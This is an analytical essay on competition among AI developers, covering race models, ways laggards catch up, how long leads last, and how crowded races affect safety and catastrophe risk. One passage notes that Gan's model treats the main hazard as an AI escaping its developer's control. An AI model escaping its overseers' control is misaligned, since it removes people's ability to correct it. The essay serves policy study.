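The calculation starts with the last stage and works back to the start, using the value of each position to work out the positions that lead to it. If both firms have one stage left, they make the same effort *x*, so each wins half the time and expects to gain 1/2 − *x*/4 after its costs. Winning raises that gain to 1, so the rule gives *x* = 1 − (1/2 − *x*/4), and *x* is 0.667. The table shows a firm's effort in each position.

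| Stages the firm has left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

The two firms' combined effort starts at 0.60. It falls to 0.50 when one firm completes a stage, and to 0.24 if the same firm completes another. If the follower instead catches up, combined effort rises to 0.72, and it reaches 1.33 when both are on the last stage. The firms try hardest when they are level and close to the end, because the next success then nearly decides the race. Completing one stage would raise the expected gain of a follower two stages behind only from $14 million to $83 million, because it would still be behind. A leader that far ahead already expects to gain $830 million, so it also has little reason to hurry.

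Even a short lead is valuable. The firm that completes the first stage raises its chance of winning from 50% to 77%. A leader with one stage left wins 80% of the time against a follower with two left, and 94% of the time against a follower with three. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found the same pattern more generally, with leaders trying harder than followers and effort rising as the gap narrows.

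The follower in this race never quits completely, because a small effort costs almost nothing. This assumption fits AI poorly, because a developer needs a very large data centre before it can train a competitive model. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models a two-stage race in which firms pay a fixed cost to stay in. A follower in that race sometimes quits as soon as it falls behind, most often when the fixed cost is high or the prize is small. In the paper's simulations, a follower that stayed in never increased its effort when it fell behind, but both firms increased their effort if it caught up.

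Smaller prizes along the way can keep a distant follower in the race. In *Multi-battle contests*, Konrad and Kovenock (2006) assume that whoever spends most wins each stage, with no luck involved. Without stage prizes, a firm far enough behind gives up. If each stage also carries a prize, the two firms compete for it on equal terms, and the one behind wins about half the time. It can then catch up, and total spending in a long race may exceed the value of the final prize. AI developers receive such prizes, since a model that is the best at some task for a few months brings in customers even if its developer is behind in most other respects.

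### Adding a third competitor

Being slightly behind can be much worse in a race with more than two players. Doğan, Karagözoğlu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-player race*, found that once any two players have each won a battle, all the others stop trying, leaving a race between those two. *A model of intra-group tug-of-war* attributes this to an extreme form of discouragement, in which a player who has fallen behind two others would rather quit than continue.

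Luck weakens this result. In a two-player tug-of-war with some chance in every battle, Karagözoğlu and Sağlam found that players keep trying until the last battle and that the advantage is likely to shift between them. Extending Vickers's race to three firms suggests that a firm tries less when it is behind two rivals instead of one. A firm with two stages left that faces one leader on the last stage makes an effort of 0.250, expects to gain $83 million and wins 20% of the time. Against two such leaders, its effort falls to 0.187, its expected gain to about $13 million and its chance of winning to 4%. A modest fixed cost would then be enough to make it quit. Each leader makes an effort of 0.687, compared with 0.378 when its only rival is the firm behind.

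In a two-firm race, the gap between the firms determines how hard both try. With three firms, the same gap can lead to very different behaviour. A leader may relax when a rival drops back if that is its only rival, but not if another is level with it. A laggard's decision to quit may not affect the leader. Two laggards may compete mainly with each other if second place is worth having. The two-firm results do not show which of these happens, or whether the leader works harder when a laggard catches up with the second-placed firm.

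Meta and SpaceXAI had less compute than at least three rivals at the end of 2025, yet both later planned much larger investments. One would not expect this from Doğan and colleagues' model. Likely reasons include stage prizes and wealthy parent companies. Both companies may also hope to leapfrog, perhaps by taking larger risks than the leaders. But these models assume that a firm has to complete every stage by its own effort, whereas AI developers can often use what their rivals have already done.

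### Ways of catching up

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. How far this is true depends on what the laggard takes from the leader.

The most open way for a trailing developer to catch up is to use published research. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Published models help too. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and after R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built it. In these cases the leader's progress directly sped up its rivals, but only because the leader chose to publish.

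Even a secret method can help rivals once they know it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1, but competitors could now pursue an approach they knew worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson regard this as their most significant example. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because researchers had long discussed the idea and DeepSeek may have started work on it before o1 appeared.

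Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has described what it calls industrial-scale distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. DeepSeek's V3 model also repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, which suggests that it was trained on ChatGPT's answers, although such answers are also common on the public web. Distillation lets the leader's progress help those behind, because a better model gives better answers to learn from. This requires access to the model, so a developer can prevent it by keeping its best model for internal use instead of releasing it to customers.

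Researchers who move to another developer bring what they know, including what failed. The more a leading developer has learned, the more its researchers are worth to a competitor. Mark Zuckerberg offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion, according to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The offers show how highly Meta valued what these researchers knew. They are weaker evidence that hiring lets a developer catch up, since Meta was still trying to do so in May 2026.

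More efficient algorithms help laggards less. A method that needs less compute lets a laggard reach a given level with fewer chips, but the leader can use the same method on more chips, so the gap may not narrow. Arbel and Tokson think that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese developers to find efficient methods, and that o1 moved the competition towards algorithms, where those developers can innovate as well as follow. The Astral Codex Ten post disputes that Chinese models are more efficient and attributes most claims of greater efficiency to mistakes in counting chips. According to both sources, new methods spread quickly between the two countries, which makes it hard for either to keep an algorithmic advantage.

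A developer that is behind but has enough money can rent compute instead of spending years building its own. Unlike the other ways of catching up, this one gets harder as the leader advances, because the leader buys and rents from the same limited supply. Cloud providers have already tightened their terms for startups.

A developer that is behind could steal a model's weights and get the trained model without paying to train it. Arbel and Tokson consider the networked data centres of AI companies easier targets than classified nuclear facilities. They mention at least one known breach in which intruders stole proprietary data from a major AI company, but do not report a theft of a leading model's weights. As a leader progresses, its weights become more valuable to steal, and it may protect them less well if it is rushing. A thief would still need many chips to run a large model widely, and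 would not automatically know how to build the next one.

A few companies and countries, however, have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to the factories, capital and practical manufacturing knowledge that those technologies need. AI only partly resembles them, because its data centres are hard to copy but its methods are easy to copy. A leader that advances mainly through new ideas is therefore likely to help its rivals advance more than a leader that advances mainly by building data centres.

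### How long leads last

Since GPT-4 lost the top spot on the Epoch Capabilities Index in February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted only a little over three months. Some of these changes may be developers replacing their own best models. The figures also don't measure the size of each lead. The frontier advances by an average of 14 points a year, or about two points in seven weeks.

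The best-measured lag is between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. More than a year passed before an open model, the largest version of Llama 3, matched GPT-4 on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* R1 followed o1 much sooner but did not fully close the gap. Epoch AI at first found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, on its own index. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points.

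Those two measures of the lag don't quite match, because the frontier would take about seven months, not four, to gain eight points at its average rate. Other tests show lags close to the longer figure. Open-weight models were about seven months behind in judging the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber tasks. A range of four to seven months is probably a fairer summary than any single number.

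A steady lag means the developers behind are improving about as fast as the leaders. Open models have stayed close to the frontier as it advanced a long way, but since 2025 they have not come noticeably closer. This fits a race in which imitating the leaders is quick but overtaking them is difficult, not one in which the firms behind become discouraged and slow down.

The gap between the United States and China looks larger in compute than in capability. The Astral Codex Ten post put American compute at ten times China's in 2025 and converted this into a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation. It also cited projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing exports of advanced chips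 to China could reduce the American advantage to about two to one.

The lead of one to two years is a rough estimate, and the post's account of the race comes mostly from personal conversations. Chinese developers such as Z.ai and DeepSeek make some of the strongest open-weight models, and a lag of four to seven months is clearly shorter than one to two years. If both estimates are about right, copying and learning from American models may save Chinese developers several months or more. But test scores measure only how good a model is. A country with a tenth of the compute may have a model nearly as good as the leader's but be able to run far fewer copies of it.

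### Alternatives to chasing the leader

A developer that cannot reach the frontier can still do well, for example by publishing its models. Customers will not pay much for a model that is clearly second best, so a laggard gives up little income by releasing it. The laggard may also learn from what others do with the model, as Meta tried to do after DeepSeek used Llama. Publishing also helps other laggards, which increases competition for any leader that charges for access.

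Some of those behind specialise. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production and accept models one to two years behind in the meantime. It would try to win by using those models sooner in factories, robots, drones and weapons. Individual companies can do something similar by competing on price, speed or reliability.

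Developers that are behind can also combine with other companies, as xAI did when it gained a wealthy parent by joining SpaceX. A merger between developers would pool their chips immediately, though their staff, methods and customers would be harder to combine. Together, Meta and SpaceXAI had about 1.62 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly as many as Google DeepMind.

SpaceXAI instead helped a competitor by renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The deal is worth up to $45 billion over several years, about half of what SpaceX plans to invest in 2026 alone. That income does not depend on whether SpaceXAI ever builds the best model. The site's 300,000 H100-equivalents equaled a quarter of all the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and more than half of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

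The deal would have made less sense in a race between two developers, where the laggard could rent its chips only to the leader. With several developers, a laggard can earn money by strengthening one rival against another. SpaceXAI is still in the race, since it kept the newer Colossus 2 and SpaceX plans to invest far more in 2027. But SpaceXAI has given up some of its chance of catching up soon in exchange for a more certain income.

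### Whether the race has a finish line

Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of an AI race. The space race had a clear end, the Moon landing, but they see no comparable event in AI. In their view, a country that gets ahead keeps its advantage only until its rival catches up. It could make the advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, threatening it with annihilation or destroying its ability to do AI research. They also doubt that a company could keep a lasting lead, because customers can switch easily between models and AI products have few network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

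If they are right, much of the reason to quit disappears. The argument for ε-preemption works backwards from the end of the race, so it needs the race to have an end. In a race without one, a laggard would only need to earn enough from each generation of models to pay for the next. It could still lose by running out of money, which is a more immediate danger for a startup than for Google or Meta.

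The main objection is that AI may begin to improve itself, so a small lead could grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson reply that technological progress usually meets diminishing returns, that chips and electricity would limit it, and that competitors would soon start improving their systems the same way. This reply is convincing if progress stays gradual. If progress becomes much faster, a lag of a few months could matter far more than it does now. With a constant four-month lag, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.26 if capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year. If capability doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 16 and may have time to do something that its rival cannot undo. The Astral Codex Ten post makes a related argument that China's willingness to stay one or two years behind suggests Chinese leaders do not expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more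 capable than any human.

A race without a finish line can also produce a lasting leader. Vickers studied two firms that compete for a series of improvements, and found that the result depends on how they compete for customers. If they compete mainly on price, the more advanced firm wins every improvement and moves further ahead. If they compete less intensely and no single improvement is too large, the firm behind can win the next one, and the lead alternates.

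Suppose a price war gives the leader a profit equal to its lead and leaves the follower with none. The leader is at level 2, the follower is at level 1, and level 3 is on offer. The leader would be two levels ahead if it won, while the follower would be only one level ahead. Winning is therefore worth 2 to the leader and 1 to the follower, so the leader will pay more for level 3.

This complicates the claim that interchangeable products prevent lasting leads. Customers who switch easily make price wars more likely, and in Vickers's model price wars favour the leader. But AI developers can copy each other, unlike the firms in his model. The lead has changed hands often since 2024, which looks more like his case where firms alternate in the lead. This happened when demand for AI exceeded supply and developers had less need to compete on price. A period of spare capacity and falling prices would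 be a harder test of whether laggards can keep up.

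## Does a more crowded race make developers less careful?

A developer struggling to keep up can also speed up by doing less safety work. It can test a new system for weeks instead of months, or move chips from safety research to capability research. In most models of AI races, the danger of a catastrophe that would harm every developer restrains each one less as more rivals join. The size of this effect varies between models, and in some cases extra rivals lower the risk of catastrophe.

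### Safety as the price of speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

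If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, however many rivals it has. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. In return it accepts an extra chance *ε* of disaster, but only in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. Gain and loss balance when

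*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. A new rival leaves the gain from cutting corners unchanged and lowers the cost. The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 0.5. When *μ* is 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the widest possible difference in capability. When *μ* is 5, capability matters much more than risk-taking.

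| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, *μ* = 1 | Each team knows only its own, *μ* = 1 | Each team knows only its own, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 1.3% |

In the case shown in the last column, adding teams makes the race safer, because only teams that know they are weak take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, because extra teams raise the risk in most of their other cases.

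Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product, so halving enmity improves safety as much as halving the number of teams. Enmity is partly financial. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms that promise in advance to share very large profits. The promise makes losing the race less costly and, unlike a merger, leaves the firms separate.

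### When enforcing safety does harm

All these results assume that safety is worthwhile at any speed of development. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, drop that assumption and find races in which developers as a group do better without precautions. In their model, developers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium. Some always work safely, some never do, and some start safely and then do whatever their rival did last.

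An unsafe developer works *v* times as fast as a safe one, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything. When the final prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, only two comparisons matter. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives *v* times as fast and each developer keeps its share with probability 1 − *p*. All developers therefore do better by being safe if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, if

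*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. With two developers, safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful without any rule. Between the thresholds, they would all be better off working safely but end up working unsafely, so a rule helps them. Below 33%, a rule enforcing safety does harm. At a risk of 20%, for example, unsafe developers earn 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much as safe ones, so the rule would reduce their income by a sixth.

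Adding developers mainly moves the upper threshold, according to Han and colleagues. If *N* developers split the prize when they tie, and each kind of developer meets every possible mix of rivals equally often, the upper threshold becomes

1 − 1/[*vN*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*)].

The upper threshold rises from 88% with three developers to 94% with five, while the lower threshold stays at 33%. A more crowded race therefore makes developers less likely to choose safety without a rule, but it does not change when safety is worth enforcing.

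When the prize is far away, steady income matters more than speed, and safe developers usually take over. In some of those cases, more risk-taking would have raised every developer's income, and Han and colleagues suggest promoting it. But they measure social welfare as the developers' average income, which leaves out people who would share the damage from a setback but not the prize. A one-in-five chance of a setback is a worse gamble for those people, and counting them would shrink the range of cases in which enforcing safety does harm.

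### A prize not worth winning

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe if it wins. When more firms divide the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

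In *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, a seminar talk on the model, Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) describe two opposing effects of an extra rival. Each firm has fewer resources and less influence on who wins, so it has less reason to race. But a firm suffers from its own lack of safety only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often, so it has less reason to be careful. The second effect is the one in Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

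A simpler race with made-up numbers illustrates the balance. Firms' spending on speed determines their chances of winning, as in the Tullock contest. If the winner puts a share *a* of its resources into speed, the chance of catastrophe is 30% × √*a*. The winner gets 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 400 if there is one. The table shows the equilibrium. Its last two columns give a firm's expected result if it wins and if a rival wins, including the risk of catastrophe.

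| Number of firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Result if the firm wins | Result if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 17% | 17 | −67 |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | −5 | −84 |
| 5 | 65% | 24% | −21 | −97 |

With three firms, even the winner has a negative expected payoff. No firm quits, though, because a firm that leaves the race still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, and an expected loss of 5 is better than one of 84. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size in their model, above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. Firms race anyway "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026).

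Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. If the number of firms is below a critical size, it also makes AGI less dangerous on arrival, because each firm can put more into safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. A tax on chips or a limit on compute could therefore increase the danger when only a few firms are racing.

The model also fits what some executives have said. According to *Racing to Ruin*, in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. A chief executive in a race not worth winning would want a pause that applied to everyone, but one who merely wanted to sound responsible could say the same thing, so the remarks are weak evidence for the model.

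### Whether a larger catastrophe deters anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers would not stop, however bad the possible catastrophe. The argument uses real options theory, which treats an investment as something a firm can make now or later. A firm that risks a costly mistake normally gains by waiting, but in this race the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both competitors equally, whoever causes it.

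Suppose deployment has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of two firms 1,000, and otherwise earns 100 for the first firm to deploy. A firm that deploys first expects 80 − 200 = −120. If it waits and its rival deploys instead, it expects −200, so deploying is better by 80. If the catastrophe costs 10,000, the figures are −1,920 and −2,000, and deploying is still better by 80, because the firm's expected loss from the catastrophe is the same whichever firm deploys.

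Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms deploy despite an expected loss. The region grows with the size of the catastrophe. In the example, firms deploy for a prize of 100 whether they face a 20% chance of losing 1,000 or 10,000, though the prize would have to be worth at least 250 to justify the first risk and 2,500 to justify the second. Tan also expects smaller disasters to be useless as warnings, because firms would still have the same advantage from being first.

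The cancellation depends on two assumptions, one of which is that a firm chooses only when to deploy. If a firm can also choose how safe to make its system, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a larger loss makes it more careful. In the simplified race above, raising the loss from 400 to 900 lowers the chance of catastrophe with three firms from 21% to 12%.

Tan also assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. *Racing to Ruin* considers firms that see at once when a rival stops for good. Their race ends at a limited level of technology, because a firm that stops can count on the others to follow. This holds for any number of firms. The last firm still active prefers to stop. The second-to-last knows this, so it can stop too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium.

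Trust is harder to maintain in a crowded race. If a firm thinks each rival has an independent 5% chance of never stopping, it should expect a 5% chance of an endless race with one rival and about a 19% chance with four. *Racing to Ruin* analyses this kind of distrust only in a race between two firms, where a firm that trusts its rival too little never stops.

Tan proposes making the firm that deploys pay for the damage. Because only one firm pays, the payment does not cancel out. In the two-firm model, it must reach twice the loss to each firm, because two firms suffer. By the same logic, a race among five firms would need a payment of five times the loss. No firm could pay that much, and nobody could collect after a true catastrophe. Tan replies that the threat of liability still deters, because a developer cannot tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable. This is plausible for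 disasters that a company could pay for, but for larger ones, bankruptcy limits what the company can lose.

### How much danger is worth a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies how much danger a developer will accept to avoid losing a month. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research, while another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to customers.

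Slower development gives safety research more time before models reach each level of capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing shortens the time for safety work at every level, including measuring how dangerous a model is. But a slower lab also spends longer operating models that are already dangerous. In Gan's model, the value of a month is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard over the whole period. Without any safety learning, delay would only add danger, so its value would be negative.

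A lab's expected payoff is

(chance that no catastrophe happens) × (discount for time) × (*Πp* + *B*),

where *Π* is a commercial prize, *p* is the lab's chance of winning it, and *B* is what the lab is worth even if a rival wins. All labs lose everything in a catastrophe. For three equal labs, with a prize worth three times *B*, the reasons to arrive a month sooner are as follows.

- **Time.** Money now is worth more than money later. The discount rate *r* is 0.25% a month, so a month sooner adds 0.25% to the lab's payoff.
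- **The prize.** Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any rival by *e*^*κ*, with *κ* = 0.075. Starting from a one-in-three chance, a small head start raises the chance of winning by *κ* × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points, for each month. A prize of 3*B* makes this worth 0.05*B*. The lab expects to be worth 2*B* in all, so the gain is 2.5%.

The lab therefore gives up 2.75% of its payoff by waiting a month. If it slows alone, it reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard. It agrees to wait only if a month's delay by the whole industry would cut the hazard by 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25%. For *N* labs, the same steps give Gan's hurdle:

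*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*Π*/(*Π* + *NB*).

The term *Nr* grows because each lab controls a smaller part of the danger. The prize term grows because a head start takes winning chances from more rivals. The prize's share of the labs' combined potential value, *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*), shrinks as labs join, but more slowly than *N* − 1 rises. If one rule slowed every lab equally, all of the hazard would count and no lab would lose ground, so the hurdle would be only *r*, or 0.25% a month.

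| Labs | *Nr* (% a month) | Prize term (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

At 95%, the labs can't go any faster because the remaining 5% goes to safety, so adding a fifth lab changes nothing. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

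These figures describe one scenario, and the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The three-lab row is mostly assumed. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and Gan chose *κ* so that three labs would put half their compute into research. Only the rows for two and four labs follow from the model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the three-lab hurdle falls to 1.7% a month. If it is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes three labs put half their compute into research. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median chance is only 5% to 10%, though not for the same event.

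Whether adding labs makes each one less careful also depends on an assumption about danger. In the table, the industry's total hazard is the same for any number of labs if they all use the same research share, so a fourth lab reduces each existing lab's share of the danger. It may be more natural to give each lab a fixed hazard of its own, because every lab trains its own dangerous models. Gan's formula for that case gives hurdles of 7.5%, 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.5% a month for two, three, four and five labs. Beyond three labs, each lab becomes slightly more patient because the prize is a smaller part of what it has at stake.

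The total danger still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five. If every lab kept half its compute in research, the chance of catastrophe would be 60% with two labs, 75% with three and 84% with four, only because more labs could cause a catastrophe. A crowded race can therefore be more dangerous even if each developer is somewhat more careful.

Requiring more safety research helps less than one might expect, because it makes speed less dangerous and labs use some of the benefit to go faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, three racing labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all the compute they have left, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

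### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make developers hold back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. An unsafe system causes serious harm, but its owner can withdraw it once the danger is known. Because AI systems resemble each other, a firm can learn something about the safety of its own system from its rival's release.

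Suppose an early release costs a firm 10 on average but reveals whether both firms' systems are safe, which is worth 8 to each firm. If one firm released early, the two together would gain 6, but the firm that released would lose 2, so both wait. If reaching customers first were worth more than 2, one of them would release. With a larger advantage, both may rush, as in the other models.

The quality of private testing also affects when firms release. If tests reveal every danger, a firm has nothing to learn from its rival's release, and the only reason to release early is to get ahead. Choi and colleagues find that firms are most likely to release too early when the chance of an unsafe system is fairly low. At higher risks, they may wait too long, hoping to learn from each other, and at very high risks nobody releases, with or without competition. The paper also describes a race driven by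 fear of missing out, in which each firm releases early only because it expects the other to.

This result fits failures that a developer can undo, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice until its owner withdraws it. It provides little reassurance about irreversible catastrophes. It also covers only two firms. With five, a cautious developer would have more rivals to learn from, but there would also be a greater chance that one of them rushed ahead and took the customers. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

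### Publishing every discovery

In Gan's model, labs also stop racing if each one publishes all its capability findings immediately. They then share one frontier, so none can get ahead and the prize term disappears. Each lab's research moves that frontier by only 1/*N* of what the whole industry would achieve, and it brings forward everyone's arrival and raises everyone's hazard in the same proportion. The lab therefore compares *V*/*N* with *r*/*N*, where *V* is the value of a month, and accepts a delay whenever *V* is at least *r*, which is the same condition as under a common rule.

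In this model, full publication lowers risk more than just removing the reward for arriving first. With three labs and no such reward, each lab would put 0.33% of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. With full publication, the average share falls to 0.06% and the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

In practice, publication is slower and less complete. A lab that published after three months would have a three-month head start, which multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.25 at Gan's value of *κ*. Open-weight releases are even less complete, because a developer can release a model's weights without explaining how it trained the model.

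The hazard Gan considers is also mainly that an AI escapes its developer's control. It does not include criminals or hostile governments using published methods. Foreign rivals would also get the findings, and could keep their own private. Full publication is therefore more useful for explaining why labs race than as a policy, at least until every serious competitor agrees to it.

### Whether fewer developers would be safer

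In most of these models, having fewer competitors is safer. In Gan's table, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving the rest enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest that a cautious public project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

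A merged lab, however, would keep the compute of both labs, whereas going from three labs to two in Gan's model removes one lab's chips. In the model, doubling a lab's compute speeds up its research by about 41% at any given level of capability. A merged lab with twice the compute and the two-lab research share of 11% would finish the takeoff period in about 23 months instead of nearly 28, losing part of the time gained by having fewer competitors.

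Even a developer with no rivals might not be careful enough. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist releases AI at the right time for society only if the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it keeps as profit. A firm that paid for a tenth of the damage, for example, would have to keep a tenth of the benefit, with the rest going to its customers. If it kept more, it would release too early.

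Concentration also creates dangers. If hospitals and banks rely on one or two AI systems, a single fault can disrupt all of them at once. With fewer developers, there are also fewer independent attempts at safety and fewer releases that others can learn from. Customers would probably pay higher prices and wait longer for improvements. The payoff in Gan's model includes none of these effects, and the model leaves out both customers and revenue during the race.

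Competition law also makes it difficult for separate companies to coordinate. In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. They promised to meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. US Justice Department guidance allows some joint research and standard-setting after weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan argues that regulators should treat agreements on the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output, without assuming that an exemption would be harmless. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) goes further and discusses an international "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

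A merger within one country would also leave its foreign rivals in place. If three American developers and one Chinese developer were racing, merging the American developers would leave two competitors, perhaps more hostile to each other than before. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula with *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 whether there are four teams with enmity of 0.5 or two teams with enmity of 1, so the increase in hostility would cancel the whole benefit of the merger.

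Limiting the number of developers is also a weak substitute for limiting their speed. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs but 6% with three labs under a common rule, and those three can still compete for customers. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less, so the rule would have to bind every lab, including any in other countries, and governments would have to be able to check that each one complied.

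## Do developers take more risks when they are behind?

Without a rule that holds them to the same limits, leading and trailing developers may have different reasons to be careful. In the patent races described earlier, a firm that falls behind usually tries less hard or quits, because extra effort is unlikely to be worthwhile. But a trailing developer may still skip precautions, because doing so saves money and it has little chance of winning to protect. However, a failed gamble with AI could be worse for the developer than coming second.

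### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that compete to deploy a powerful technology, such as a new AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up in each period. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its level. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it least. At level 3 the technology is safe. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e*, the enmity between the states, is between 0 and 1. If there is a disaster, both get −1, which is always worse than losing.

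A simplified version shows the choice a laggard faces. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *p*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses. Waiting is worth −*e* and deploying is worth −*d* − (1 − *p* − *d*)*e*, so the laggard deploys if

*e*(*p* + *d*) > *d*.

A state that is level with its rival has an even chance of winning if it waits, so it has only half as much to gain from deploying, and *e*/2 replaces *e*. The table applies these rules to made-up probabilities. A state that has caught up can deploy the same version with less risk because it understands that version better.

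| Position | Chance that deploying wins | Chance that it causes a disaster | Deploys if enmity is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 2% | 10% | 83% |
| Slightly behind | 20% | 10% | 33% |
| Level | 28% | 2% | 13% |

If enmity is 25%, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up and then accepts a 2% risk, so a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. If enmity is 50%, the state still takes no risk while it is far behind, but it accepts a 10% risk when it is slightly behind and a 2% risk once it has caught up.

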